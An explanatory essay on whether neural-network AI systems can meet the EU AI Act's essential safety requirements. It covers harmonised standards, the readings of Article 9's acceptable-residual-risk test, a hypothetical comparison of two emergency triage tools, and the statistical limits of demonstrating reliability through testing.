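# Whether some AI systems are too complex to meet essential safety requirements, and what regulators should do if they are

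## The argument that a safety requirement may be impossible to meet

European Union product safety law sets the results a product must achieve and leaves most of the engineering to technical standards. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends this method to artificial intelligence. It sets binding safety outcomes, which EU lawyers call essential requirements, for high-risk AI systems. These are systems that can seriously harm people, such as software that screens job applicants, ranks patients or performs a safety function in a machine.

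While the Act was still a draft, Hadrien Pouget asked in *EU’s AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist* (2023) whether some systems might be so complex that no "suitable risk management measures" exist for them. Pouget was then an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and had published technical work on verifying AI systems. He thought that the essential requirements might be impossible to meet in such cases, and that regulators should then reject the system rather than change the requirement. He was thinking mainly of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted on data rather than from rules written by hand.

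### How EU product law works

According to SESEC's *Standards & Legislation in Europe*, the method dates from 7 May 1985, when the Council of Ministers resolved that common European product rules should set only essential requirements, preferably in terms of performance. In 2008 the EU added model provisions for its product laws to share, including rules on who may assess a product and how. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026) describes this framework and the European Commission's planned overhaul of it.

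Legislators first write the essential requirements, which they deliberately keep loose. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives two examples from the Act: people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and its data must have "appropriate statistical properties". The Act sets no number or test for either.

The Commission then asks the European standards organisations, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) describes the process. Experts from the national standards bodies draft a text, without pay from CEN or CENELEC. The national bodies comment and vote on it, CEN and CENELEC publish it, and the Commission checks it against the original request. If the text passes, it becomes a harmonised standard only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If the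 standards organisations fail to deliver, the Commission can write its own "common specifications".

Citation carries a legal benefit called the presumption of conformity. If a provider (the company or body that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name) follows the standard, courts and regulators will presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a maker that chooses another technical solution must prove that its product conforms, according to EU-OSHA's *European standards*. This is a heavy burden for AI providers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that without standards, every provider would have to devise its own proof, and every assessor would have to judge evidence unlike any other provider's.

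Before the system goes on sale, it must be assessed, either by the provider itself or by a notified body, which is an outside organisation with official authority to assess products. After that, the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, can order a non-compliant product off the market. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office takes over the market surveillance role for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (a model that can do many different tasks and goes into many products, such as the one behind a chatbot). There are exceptions, notably where a sectoral regulator is already in charge.

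Two features of the AI Act strain this system, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025). The Act protects fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, in addition to the health and safety that earlier laws of this type covered. It also regulates a technology found in every class of product, whereas the earlier laws dealt with one class at a time.

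### Pouget's premises

Pouget did not number his argument, but it comes apart into four steps:

1. Neural networks fail in ways that nobody anticipates.
2. No known test, development practice or explanation tool closes that gap.
3. A harmonised standard must offer an "objectively verifiable" way of meeting the law, so its authors cannot cover the gap with general advice.
4. For high-risk uses of neural networks, therefore, the essential requirements may be impossible to meet.

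Pouget supported the claim about unforeseen failure with well-known cases. Some image classifiers had learned to recognise the background of a photograph instead of the object in it. Others relied on pixel patterns invisible to the human eye, which researchers discovered only because someone thought to look. Users got OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to produce potentially dangerous content within hours, although its developers had worked to prevent that. The cases illustrate that a tester can check only for failures somebody has thought of. But they are anecdotes, so one cannot infer from them how often a carefully tested network would fail in, say, a hospital.

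The boldest of the four claims is that nothing closes the gap. Pouget wrote of failures such as a Tesla on autopilot missing a stop sign: "No such best practices, interventions, or tests currently exist." He was no more hopeful about explanation tools, which are meant to show a human overseer why a network made a decision. A 2020 study had shown that people could abuse two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, to make untrustworthy models look reliable. A single discovery could make Pouget's claim out of date, and he allowed for this by saying it held "barring leaps in knowledge within the next few years".

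Medical testing offers a clear example of what "objectively verifiable" requires. Pouget and Zuhdi describe a common specification for tests that detect HIV or the virus behind Covid-19. It fixes how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, which figures to record and what thresholds the product must pass, so two laboratories that follow it have little to disagree about. Food safety is similar. A lab measures the lead in a sample and compares it with a limit in parts per million. Pouget contrasted these examples with the draft risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, under which a company plans and documents its "responses to the most significant risks". An auditor can confirm that the company has a plan without learning whether the plan works. Pouget expected consultants from Ernst & Young, working for the Commission, to reject European drafts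 that were this vague. The Commission has since decided to check the drafts itself.

The last step is the weakest. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the lack of one does not prove that no system meets the requirement. A provider might still satisfy a regulator some other way. Pouget attributes the trouble with standards to the fact that the experts who would write them do not know how to build or test a reliable network. That inference is fair but not conclusive, and it assumes that the requirement is clear enough for a system to fail it.

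He also argues that if a system falls short of the bare minimum, the system should change, not the minimum. This is a value judgement that technical evidence cannot settle. Someone could accept every premise above and still reject it because they think legislators set the minimum in the wrong place.

Pouget was pessimistic about neural networks in the high-risk uses that the Act was written to govern. For narrow, low-risk applications, he thought today's imperfect tools "could be enough" when combined with standards written for the particular application. He also expected rules on monitoring and record-keeping to help weed out bad systems.

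He foresaw three possible outcomes. First, the standards organisations might write weak standards around tests that experts already know to be flawed, some of which developers can game. He thought this was perhaps the most likely outcome if the work stayed entirely with bodies in which industry has large interests. Second, the standards might prove unhelpful or unfinished, and notified bodies and market surveillance authorities would have to decide case by case, which would be slow, expensive and inconsistent. (By July 2026 the European Union was giving "the delayed preparation of standards" as one reason for amending the Act.) Third, the EU might accept that some systems cannot meet the minimum and refuse them. He favoured this last outcome, in which regulators would set a high bar and developers would have to convince the world that a given network meets it. In the meantime, Europe would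 make do with simpler and less powerful systems.

### Two tools for one job

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two software products that rank patients by urgency as they arrive in its emergency department.

Product (a) is a scoring model. It takes a dozen inputs, such as age, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Product (b) is an assistant built on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. It reads the nurse's notes, asks the patient questions in ordinary language and proposes a rank.

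Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, according to Validaitor, a company that sells AI compliance services, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a separate section on emergency calls and prioritisation. If a triage tool also counts as a medical device, its provider follows the assessment procedure for medical devices. The hospital's two products therefore face the same essential requirements, and any difference in how hard these are to meet must come from the products.

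### Three meanings of "unmeetable"

A requirement is *unachievable* if no known way of building the system would satisfy it. Suppose a triage tool were required never to rank a heart attack as non-urgent. Product (a) would fail this requirement because some people having a heart attack arrive with a dozen unremarkable readings. The model is very simple, but it lacks the information it would need to identify these cases.

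A requirement is *undemonstrable* if a system may satisfy it but nobody can show that it does. Product (b) might rank patients better than any nurse at the hospital, but the hospital could judge it only by its performance on past cases, and next winter's patients may describe their symptoms differently. Bisconti and Galisai say that for many AI systems there is no account of the inner mechanism that engineers would accept as proof of safety, so the evidence has to come from tests, statistics and structured argument.

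A requirement is *unspecifiable* if nobody can turn it into a test that independent assessors would apply with the same result. One reason is that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, and the laboratory settings that suppress this variation often do not match the conditions of real use. Another is that some requirements depend on value judgements, such as how much more often a triage tool may under-rank women than men before it counts as discriminatory. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the standard-setters at CEN and CENELEC are reluctant to fix such thresholds because they feel they lack both the expertise and the authority. Mélanie Gornet's 2025 doctoral thesis likewise finds that standards organisations keep their texts general to avoid hard choices about values. The difficulty of making these judgements applies to product (a) as much as to product (b), so not every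 failure to write a standard is evidence that the technology is too complex.

Pouget's article moves between the three. He says that engineers do not know how to make state-of-the-art systems reliable, that they do not know how to test whether a system is reliable, and that nobody is likely to write a set of tests without large holes. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Better measurement does not help if a requirement is unachievable, but it may be enough if the requirement is only undemonstrable. In that second case, a refusal keeps out a system that might have been safe and useful. If a requirement is unspecifiable, a knowledgeable assessor might still judge a single product soundly, but could not give the next assessor a rule to reuse.

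Bisconti and Galisai think that standards can overcome much of this last problem. Standards would require measured properties to stay stable under controlled variation, rather than require identical outputs. General standards would define the tests, and a standard for clinical use would set the thresholds. A triage tool would need a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent patients whom it flags), a minimum specificity (the share of non-urgent patients whom it correctly leaves unflagged), and confidence estimates that remain reliable across demographic groups. The plan is reasonable but has not yet been carried out. It depends partly on structured safety arguments, which Bisconti and Galisai say need time and repeated validation across many products and sectors.

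### What "complex" means

Pouget's question is about "sufficiently complex systems", and at least four properties go by that name.

The number of parts is the least troublesome source of complexity. Pouget and Zuhdi compare conventional software to an engine, which may have many components, but each has an intended behaviour that engineers can check in isolation before they validate the whole. They write that most machine learning systems are more like the human body. No one designed the inner workings piece by piece, so there is no intended behaviour to check each piece against. This opacity can make inspection fail even in a system of modest size.

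A separate problem with open-ended inputs is that tests can cover very few of them. If each of product (a)'s twelve inputs falls into one of ten bands, there are a trillion possible combinations, too many to test one by one. This matters little because the model is a weighted sum, so a doctor can read the twelve weights and see how each input moves the score, whatever the others are. Product (b) accepts free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, a note of only 100 fragments can take about 10<sup>470</sup> forms, and there is no short list of weights from which a reader could predict how the assistant will treat the untested ones.

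Some systems also lack a fixed purpose. OpenAI built GPT-4 to predict the next word of a text, and people use it for almost anything. In conventional risk management, an assessor starts from a system's intended use and works out what could go wrong with it. Without an intended use, the assessor hardly knows what to test for.

A provider can address some of these properties. Once a company sells product (b) as a triage tool, assessors can evaluate it against that purpose, even if the underlying model has none. The company could also narrow the inputs by replacing free text with a form, though the assistant would lose some of its appeal and neither step would make the network less opaque.

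Some evidence suggests that assessors are more willing to accept AI systems with narrow applications. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices in Europe carried the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU law, and more than half of them were for radiology. Although no standards covered AI in such devices, Pouget and Zuhdi explain that regulators accepted them because most had a narrow application and a well-defined, closed dataset, and the regulators felt they understood the inputs and outputs. A CE mark shows that a product passed its assessment, not that it was safe in use. Still, medical devices are not obviously low-risk, which suggests that narrowness may matter more than low risk in Pouget's concession about "narrow, low-risk" applications.

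### Three responses

If a system cannot meet a requirement, regulators can respond in three ways. They can restrict it, keeping the system or a particular use of it off the market, as Pouget recommended. They can change the requirement to something that providers can achieve and assessors can check. Or they can accept a slowdown, delaying the most capable systems as a class until safety methods catch up. In the hospital example, restriction would leave product (a) in use and keep product (b) out. A changed requirement might admit product (b) on condition that it ranks patients at least as well as nurses do. A slowdown would delay the most capable models on which a company might build such an assistant, both for hospitals and for everyone else.

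## What the EU AI Act requires when risk cannot be removed

Whether a system can be too complex to meet a legal requirement depends partly on the requirement's wording. Some of the AI Act's wording requires companies only to do their best, which on its own would let every system comply, but other wording sets a level of safety that some systems might never reach.

Most of that wording is in three articles. Article 9 covers risk management, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness (whether a system keeps working when something goes wrong) and cybersecurity. Article 8 covers how providers should comply with these and the other requirements for high-risk systems.

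### Risk management step by step

Article 9 requires a provider to manage risk for as long as its system is in use. The provider goes through four steps and repeats them as new information arrives.

1. *Identify the risks.* The provider lists the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. *Estimate them.* The provider evaluates these risks and those of foreseeable misuse. Once the system is on sale, it adds any risks that monitoring brings to light.
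3. *Take measures.* The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, "in as far as technically feasible". It then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. Finally it gives information, and where appropriate training, to the organisations that will use the system.
4. *Judge what is left.* The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all these measures, must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable". This applies to each hazard and to the system as a whole.

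The provider must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. A probabilistic threshold allows some failures, so the earlier rule that a triage tool must never rank a heart attack as non-urgent is stricter than anything in Article 9. The Act leaves the choice of thresholds to the provider and any applicable standards.

Pouget's worry about unforeseen failures in neural networks already arises at the first step, because a failure that nobody anticipated is not obviously "reasonably foreseeable". The EU's 2026 amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, suggests that providers must still consider such failures before a sale, since it lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the requirements address. The phrase appears in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose but is not binding by itself.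 The recital makes sense, because a provider can foresee that its network will behave unexpectedly without foreseeing how. The provider would then have to estimate the size of a risk without knowing what the failures will be.

Article 9(3) further limits the article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving technical information. Read literally, this excludes any risk that nobody can reduce, which would exempt the cases Pouget had in mind. The exemption is probably narrower than that. Information counts as mitigation, and a warning not to use a triage tool on children lowers the risk to children, so there are few risks a provider can do nothing to reduce. The article also separately requires controls for "risks that cannot be eliminated".

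### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but it sets no numerical thresholds. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which a provider may achieve with backups or a fail-safe plan.

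What counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", according to *Recital 74* in the Commission's edition. Under Article 8, both considerations apply to every requirement for high-risk systems, including risk management. In EU product law, "state of the art" means well-established and proven techniques, so a provider does not have to keep up with the newest research.

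The wording on attacks is firmer because it omits "as possible". Systems "shall be resilient" against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, including with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The Act's next sentence softens this, since it requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". With so many relative terms, Article 15 alone is unlikely to be impossible to meet. The hardest demand is the last step of Article 9, where someone must judge the remaining risk acceptable.

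### How the wording changed

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online, an index of EU documents. The two institutions reached an informal agreement in December 2023, and the Official Journal published the final text as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* on 12 July 2024.

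Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, compared the drafts before the negotiations began. Their account, set beside the final text, shows how the central provisions developed:

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
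| Test for the remaining risk | "acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | not mentioned | included | not mentioned |

The final text also repeats, almost word for word, the Council's limit to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate. The Council had also wanted to cover only the risks "most likely to occur", but the negotiators dropped that restriction. They took the phrase "appropriate and targeted" measures from the Parliament, and it replaced the "suitable" measures in Pouget's question.

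The negotiators relaxed the duty to reduce risk but left out the Parliament's relaxation of the test for the risk that remains. The omission of "reasonably" may not matter much, since negotiators drop words for many reasons and a court might expect any judgement to be reasonable anyway. The missing clause on benefits matters more, because a provider who wants to argue that a risky tool does more good than harm has no sentence in Article 9 to cite.

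Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act without rewording Articles 8, 9 or 15. It postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest and changes how these articles apply in two other ways. First, the Act now includes a rule, already in the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, that a system satisfying that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Second, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the Commission may now limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where those laws protect people at least as well. It must adopt the details by 2 August 2027.

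### Acceptability as a floor

Article 9 does not state what happens if nobody can judge the residual risk acceptable. On the first of two possible readings, a company may not sell a system unless its residual risk is acceptable.

High-risk systems "shall comply" with the requirements under Article 8 of the Act. Under Recital 46, companies should put such systems on the market only if they comply, so that the systems do not pose "unacceptable risks" to important public interests. A provider whose system fails the last step must therefore reduce the risk further, narrow the intended use or keep the system off the market. If it sells the system anyway, the regulator can intervene. Where the Commission's AI Office is that regulator, the 2026 regulation lets a company close an investigation by promising improvements, but the Office must reject promises it considers "unable to ensure effective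 compliance".

The structure of Article 9(5) also favours this reading. The words "technically feasible" apply to reducing risk through design, while the earlier sentence requiring acceptable residual risk has no such qualification. If a provider could comply with the article just by doing everything feasible, that earlier sentence would add nothing, and lawyers generally avoid interpretations that make a sentence redundant.

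A system might therefore meet the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, records and human oversight, and still fail Article 9 because the remaining risk is too high. Article 9 requires that risk to be "acceptable" but doesn't define the term. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), Jonas Schuett offered working definitions for several of the draft Act's undefined terms. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, he also proposed extending the risk management duty to how a company manages risk as an organisation. A regulator may define the terms differently.

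The floor would also apply to systems that may be safe but cannot be shown to be. The Act requires technical documentation to "demonstrate" compliance, and the 2026 regulation restates this requirement. A provider would struggle to write that documentation if it believed its system was safe but could not show this.

### A duty that bends to what is possible

On the second reading, the Act requires only the best that established techniques allow, which a provider can always deliver. The main support for this reading is Article 8, which has providers comply with all the requirements, including that of acceptable risk, "taking into account" the state of the art. On this argument, the law cannot require anyone to reduce a risk further than proven techniques can.

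Recital 64 says measures should be "proportionate and effective", and Recital 65 asks for the most appropriate measures "in light of the state of the art in AI". The European Commission aimed for proportionality from the start, describing its 2021 proposal as limited to the "minimum necessary requirements", and did not want to hinder technological development unduly.

The duty is also flexible in practice because Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider judges first, and for many systems no outside body reviews that judgment before the system is sold. Under Recital 65, the provider should document and explain its choices. A company could write that it took every established measure, that no competitor has done better and that it therefore considers the remaining risk acceptable.

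This reading also has difficulties. To "take into account" a fact does not mean to be excused by it, and a measure that leaves a serious danger in place is hard to call "effective". Proportionality can also make a duty stricter. Teichmann's *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* treats the Act as a set of proportional controls that become stricter as risks become more severe, for example in critical infrastructure or biometric identification in public spaces. On such a scale, a provider would struggle to excuse a serious danger in an emergency department by arguing that it had done all it could.

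The floor reading better fits the sentence on residual risk, while the flexible reading better fits Article 15 and the duty to reduce risk through design. They could both be right about the parts they fit. A provider would then have to take only feasible measures, but could not sell a system that remained too dangerous after them. Some systems might therefore be unable to comply, although the Act does not specify how much risk is too much. No court has settled the matter, since the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Commission is to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which may narrow the disagreement.

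### The trouble with "as far as possible"

The regulation of medical devices shows what can happen when a law requires safety without specifying how much is enough. The legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino used this example to argue that the Commission's original wording for Article 9 was unworkable.

The Commission had taken the phrase "as far as possible" from EU device law. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, treated it as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under ALARP, a manufacturer may consider the cost of reducing a risk further, but must give safety much more weight. The Commission objected to this in 2010. The 2012 European edition of the standard clarified that manufacturers had to reduce every risk as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

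After the change, the industry group for notified bodies reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk" before a product could go on sale. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep considering costs but record them in a separate document. In practice, assessors came to accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer had reduced risk as far as possible.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same, or perhaps worse, problems with AI. The risks of AI systems are hard to predict, and a developer can always add one more safeguard. A company under such a rule has to stop somewhere but has no legitimate way to explain why it stopped there. They thought this would impose an open-ended burden on companies and encourage them to hide their real reasons, which is a bad basis for a law about trustworthy AI.

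Their evidence supports the point about confusion and evasion better than the claim that the rule was "unworkable". It consists largely of statements from industry groups and consultants, which do not show that patients lost access to good devices or that devices became less safe. The EU also repaired the rule in its 2017 device regulation, which defines reduction "as far as possible" as reduction that does not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Four years later, the Commission copied much of the surrounding language into its AI proposal but left that definition out.

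They preferred a reasonableness test drawn from negligence law. Courts applying this test consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, what a precaution costs and how far it reduces the usefulness of the activity. Judges look for an obvious disproportion between the danger and the effort to prevent it, and seldom put numbers on these factors.

Cost matters in this test because an expensive safeguard can make a useful product unaffordable. Under the guidance to ISO 14971, manufacturers can make that argument but should not use it to justify unnecessary risk. Loss of usefulness also matters. A speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent many accidents but make cars almost useless. A surgical tool that cuts with electric current is safer at low power, but below a certain level it no longer works. Finally, small risks deserve less effort than large ones.

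A reasonableness standard does not guarantee that every system can pass. Fraser and Bello y Villarino write that a well-managed system might still leave "an intolerably high level of risk relative to the benefits". They would allow regulators to refuse such a system, so their position still limits acceptable risk, though the limit depends on the system's benefits.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino also discuss the weaknesses of their proposal. People disagree about how much weight each factor deserves, and a test that considers cost may weaken the precautionary principle, under which regulators favour caution when the risks of a new technology are uncertain. The Parliament had called for the "utmost precaution" with automated decisions in justice and law enforcement. Even judges find this balancing difficult, and an engineer at a software company has much less authority to decide how much danger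 society should bear. In 2000 the Commission had called that decision "an eminently political responsibility". Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore wanted detailed guidance from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected. The final Act moves only a little in that direction. Under Recital 65, providers should involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant".

The negotiators removed "as far as possible" from Article 9, although the phrase remains in Article 15 for systems that keep learning from their own outputs. The replacement, "technically feasible", also does not specify how much risk reduction is enough, since a safeguard can be technically feasible but ruinously expensive. A company can use "reasonably" in Article 9(3) or "proportionate" in Recital 64 to argue that costs count, but it has to build that argument itself.

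### When no mature method exists

Providers may also look to the state of the art to decide when they have reduced risk enough. In a December 2022 draft request to the standards organisations, quoted by Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the Commission defined the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. The term "does not necessarily imply" research that is still experimental or has "insufficient technological maturity".

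Fraser and Bello y Villarino find this close to circular, because it is unclear whether standards must follow the state of the art or may determine it. In the medical device industry, they write, "state of the art" seems to mean something like current good practice.

The definition sensibly protects a provider from having to adopt every promising research method. But if Pouget is right, the only methods that could make a neural network reliable, or show that it is, are still immature. On the flexible reading, the provider would then have to do very little, and the technology that engineers understand least would face the weakest requirements. On the floor reading, the lack of a mature method doesn't reduce the risk, so the system has to wait until one is available.

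An assessor could also ask which state of the art is relevant. Article 8 refers to the state of the art "on AI and AI-related technologies", a category much wider than neural networks. If an older kind of model does the same job with a well-understood level of risk, the assessor might hold a neural network to that level. This would stop a provider from lowering the standard by choosing a less well understood technology.

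The EU addressed a similar problem more explicitly in 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 bans the sale of systems that foreseeably produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to a recital, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, so even the best available filter is inadequate if it does not reduce that likelihood enough.

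Legislators did not write such a condition into Article 9, though they can write one when they want to. That omission is not very strong evidence for the flexible reading, because Article 9 is two years older than the newer rule and its word "acceptable" already sets a test of the result. The newer rule does at least show that EU legislators do not always treat the state of the art as an excuse.

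### The two triage tools under Article 9

The hospital in the earlier example was choosing between product (a), the scoring model, and product (b), the assistant built on a large language model. Suppose that both providers test their tools on the records of 1,000 past heart attack patients. Before the test, they set a threshold: the tool may rank no more than 25 of these patients as non-urgent. Product (a) gets 30 wrong and product (b) gets 20 wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

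The provider of product (a) can quickly identify most of the risks, such as that some patients will have unremarkable readings and some nurses will mistype a number. The provider of product (b) faces the same risks, but its assistant may also misread an unusual phrase, invent a symptom or fail in a way that nobody has thought of.

To estimate these risks, the provider of product (a) can describe exactly which patients the model misses, and a future patient with the same readings will get the same score. The estimate holds as long as the patients the model misses do not become more common. For product (b), the 20 errors are good evidence only about patients whose cases resemble the old records.

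Both providers then add a rule that anyone with chest pain sees a nurse immediately, whatever the software proposes. Suppose this lowers the errors to 12 for product (a) and 8 for product (b). The provider of product (b) also replaces some of the free text with a form and trains the hospital's staff to question the assistant's rankings.

On the floor reading, product (a) now passes, but only because of the extra rule, so a floor can exclude simple systems too. Product (b) scores better, but its provider must show that all the residual risk is acceptable, including the risk from unforeseen failures. An assessor who accepts past records as sufficient evidence will approve it, but a stricter one will refuse it, and the hospital may lose the tool that would have missed fewer heart attacks.

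On the flexible reading, both products pass, and the provider of product (b) needs only to show that it used every established technique and documented its choices. It could make the same argument if the assistant had missed 60 patients. The assessor could best reply by pointing to product (a), a simpler tool that shows established technique can do much better at the same task. The assessor could not make this comparison for a task that only a large language model can do, such as questioning a frightened patient in ordinary language.

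If the tools are medical devices, the 2017 device regulation, which balances benefit against risk, also applies. The Commission could decide that this law protects patients as effectively as parts of Article 9 do, and limit how those parts apply to devices. The provider of product (b) could then weigh the four additional heart attacks that its assistant catches in every thousand against any errors it might make of a kind nobody has yet seen.

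## What mathematics says about proving a complex system safe

The provider of product (b) has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from errors nobody has yet seen. Testing can establish an upper bound on that risk, and statisticians can calculate how much testing a given bound requires. The amount is manageable for modest targets, but the strictest targets require thousands of years of testing.

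### How many error-free cases are enough

Suppose a system makes a dangerous error in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent of one another. The chance that it gets one case right is 1 − p, so the chance that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. An assessor who sees n cases without an error does not learn p, but can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean run very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%. The largest value of p that survives is the solution of

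(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n error-free trials, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If the hospital wants to know that a triage tool makes at most one dangerous error in 10,000 cases, it needs about 30,000 cases without such an error. A department that sees 200 patients a day would collect them in five months. If the tool makes one dangerous error during the test, the hospital needs about 47,000 cases, and if it makes two, about 63,000.

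The same reasoning casts doubt on the earlier test of product (b), which wrongly ranked 20 of 1,000 heart attack patients as non-urgent when the threshold was 25. A tool with a true error rate of 29 in 1,000 would still make 20 or fewer errors in about 5% of such tests. The tool passed, but the test did not show at the usual level of confidence that its error rate was below the threshold.

A strict test also rejects good systems. A tool that errs on average once in 10,000 cases has only a 5% chance of handling 30,000 without an error. A tool three times as safe has a 37% chance, and even one ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time. A failed test may therefore mean only that this amount of data can't show that the tool meets the requirement.

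### When failures must be very rare

Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must not fail more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They assumed a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running one copy of the system would wait, on average, over a million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and the cost of such equipment rarely allows more than ten.

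Faster testing helps only systems that act rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target, whereas a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years. Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone must also check whether each answer is right. For example, a computer could run a triage tool on 30,000 old records overnight, but doctors would have to agree on the correct rank for every patient.

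Another way around the limit is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the first six repairs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.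 To show that three particular versions are independent enough, testers would have to measure how often they fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either accept a less demanding reliability requirement or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. They found neither option "very appealing".

Littlewood and Strigini independently reached a similar view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that testing, extrapolation, redundancy and good engineering practice each support claims only up to some limit. Combining them supports stronger claims, but these still fell several orders of magnitude short of what some real applications required.

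Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on the reliability that an assessor can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they denied having set one and called the idea that all systems share the same limit "absurd". The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for testing. Cheap computing had extended it since 1993 by letting engineers simulate far more operation. The main doubt had become whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct.

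Driving lies between triage and aviation. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, starts from the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years at an average of 25 miles per hour around the clock. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. At the human rate, about 96 people would die over that distance. By 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the driverless car company Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion.

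Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, replied that testers could count crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and air bags will still prevent crashes from becoming fatal. In Bishop (2016), *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a mailing list, he used RAND's graph to estimate that about a million miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock likewise thought that a few million miles could be enough for injuries and crashes, if the cars performed perfectly. Driverless fleets have since driven enough for such comparisons. However, crash counts are evidence about deaths only if driverless cars crash in much the same ways as people do. Judged by its crash count, a car that rarely scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian would look safer than it is.

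### Why complexity matters if the formula ignores it

Under the rule of three, thirty thousand test cases without a failure support the same bound whether the tool adds up twelve numbers or runs a network with billions of them. Complexity still matters, because it determines what other evidence an assessor can have.

Suppose that in product (a), the scoring model, a dangerously low oxygen reading adds 7 points, a patient with 6 or more points is ranked urgent, and no input subtracts points. The tool will rank every patient with such a reading as urgent, whatever the other eleven inputs are. A nurse can check this in a minute, and the check covers a hundred billion combinations of the other inputs. No one can read product (b)'s network in this way, so the hospital would have to test it on low-oxygen patients one after another and apply the rule of three.

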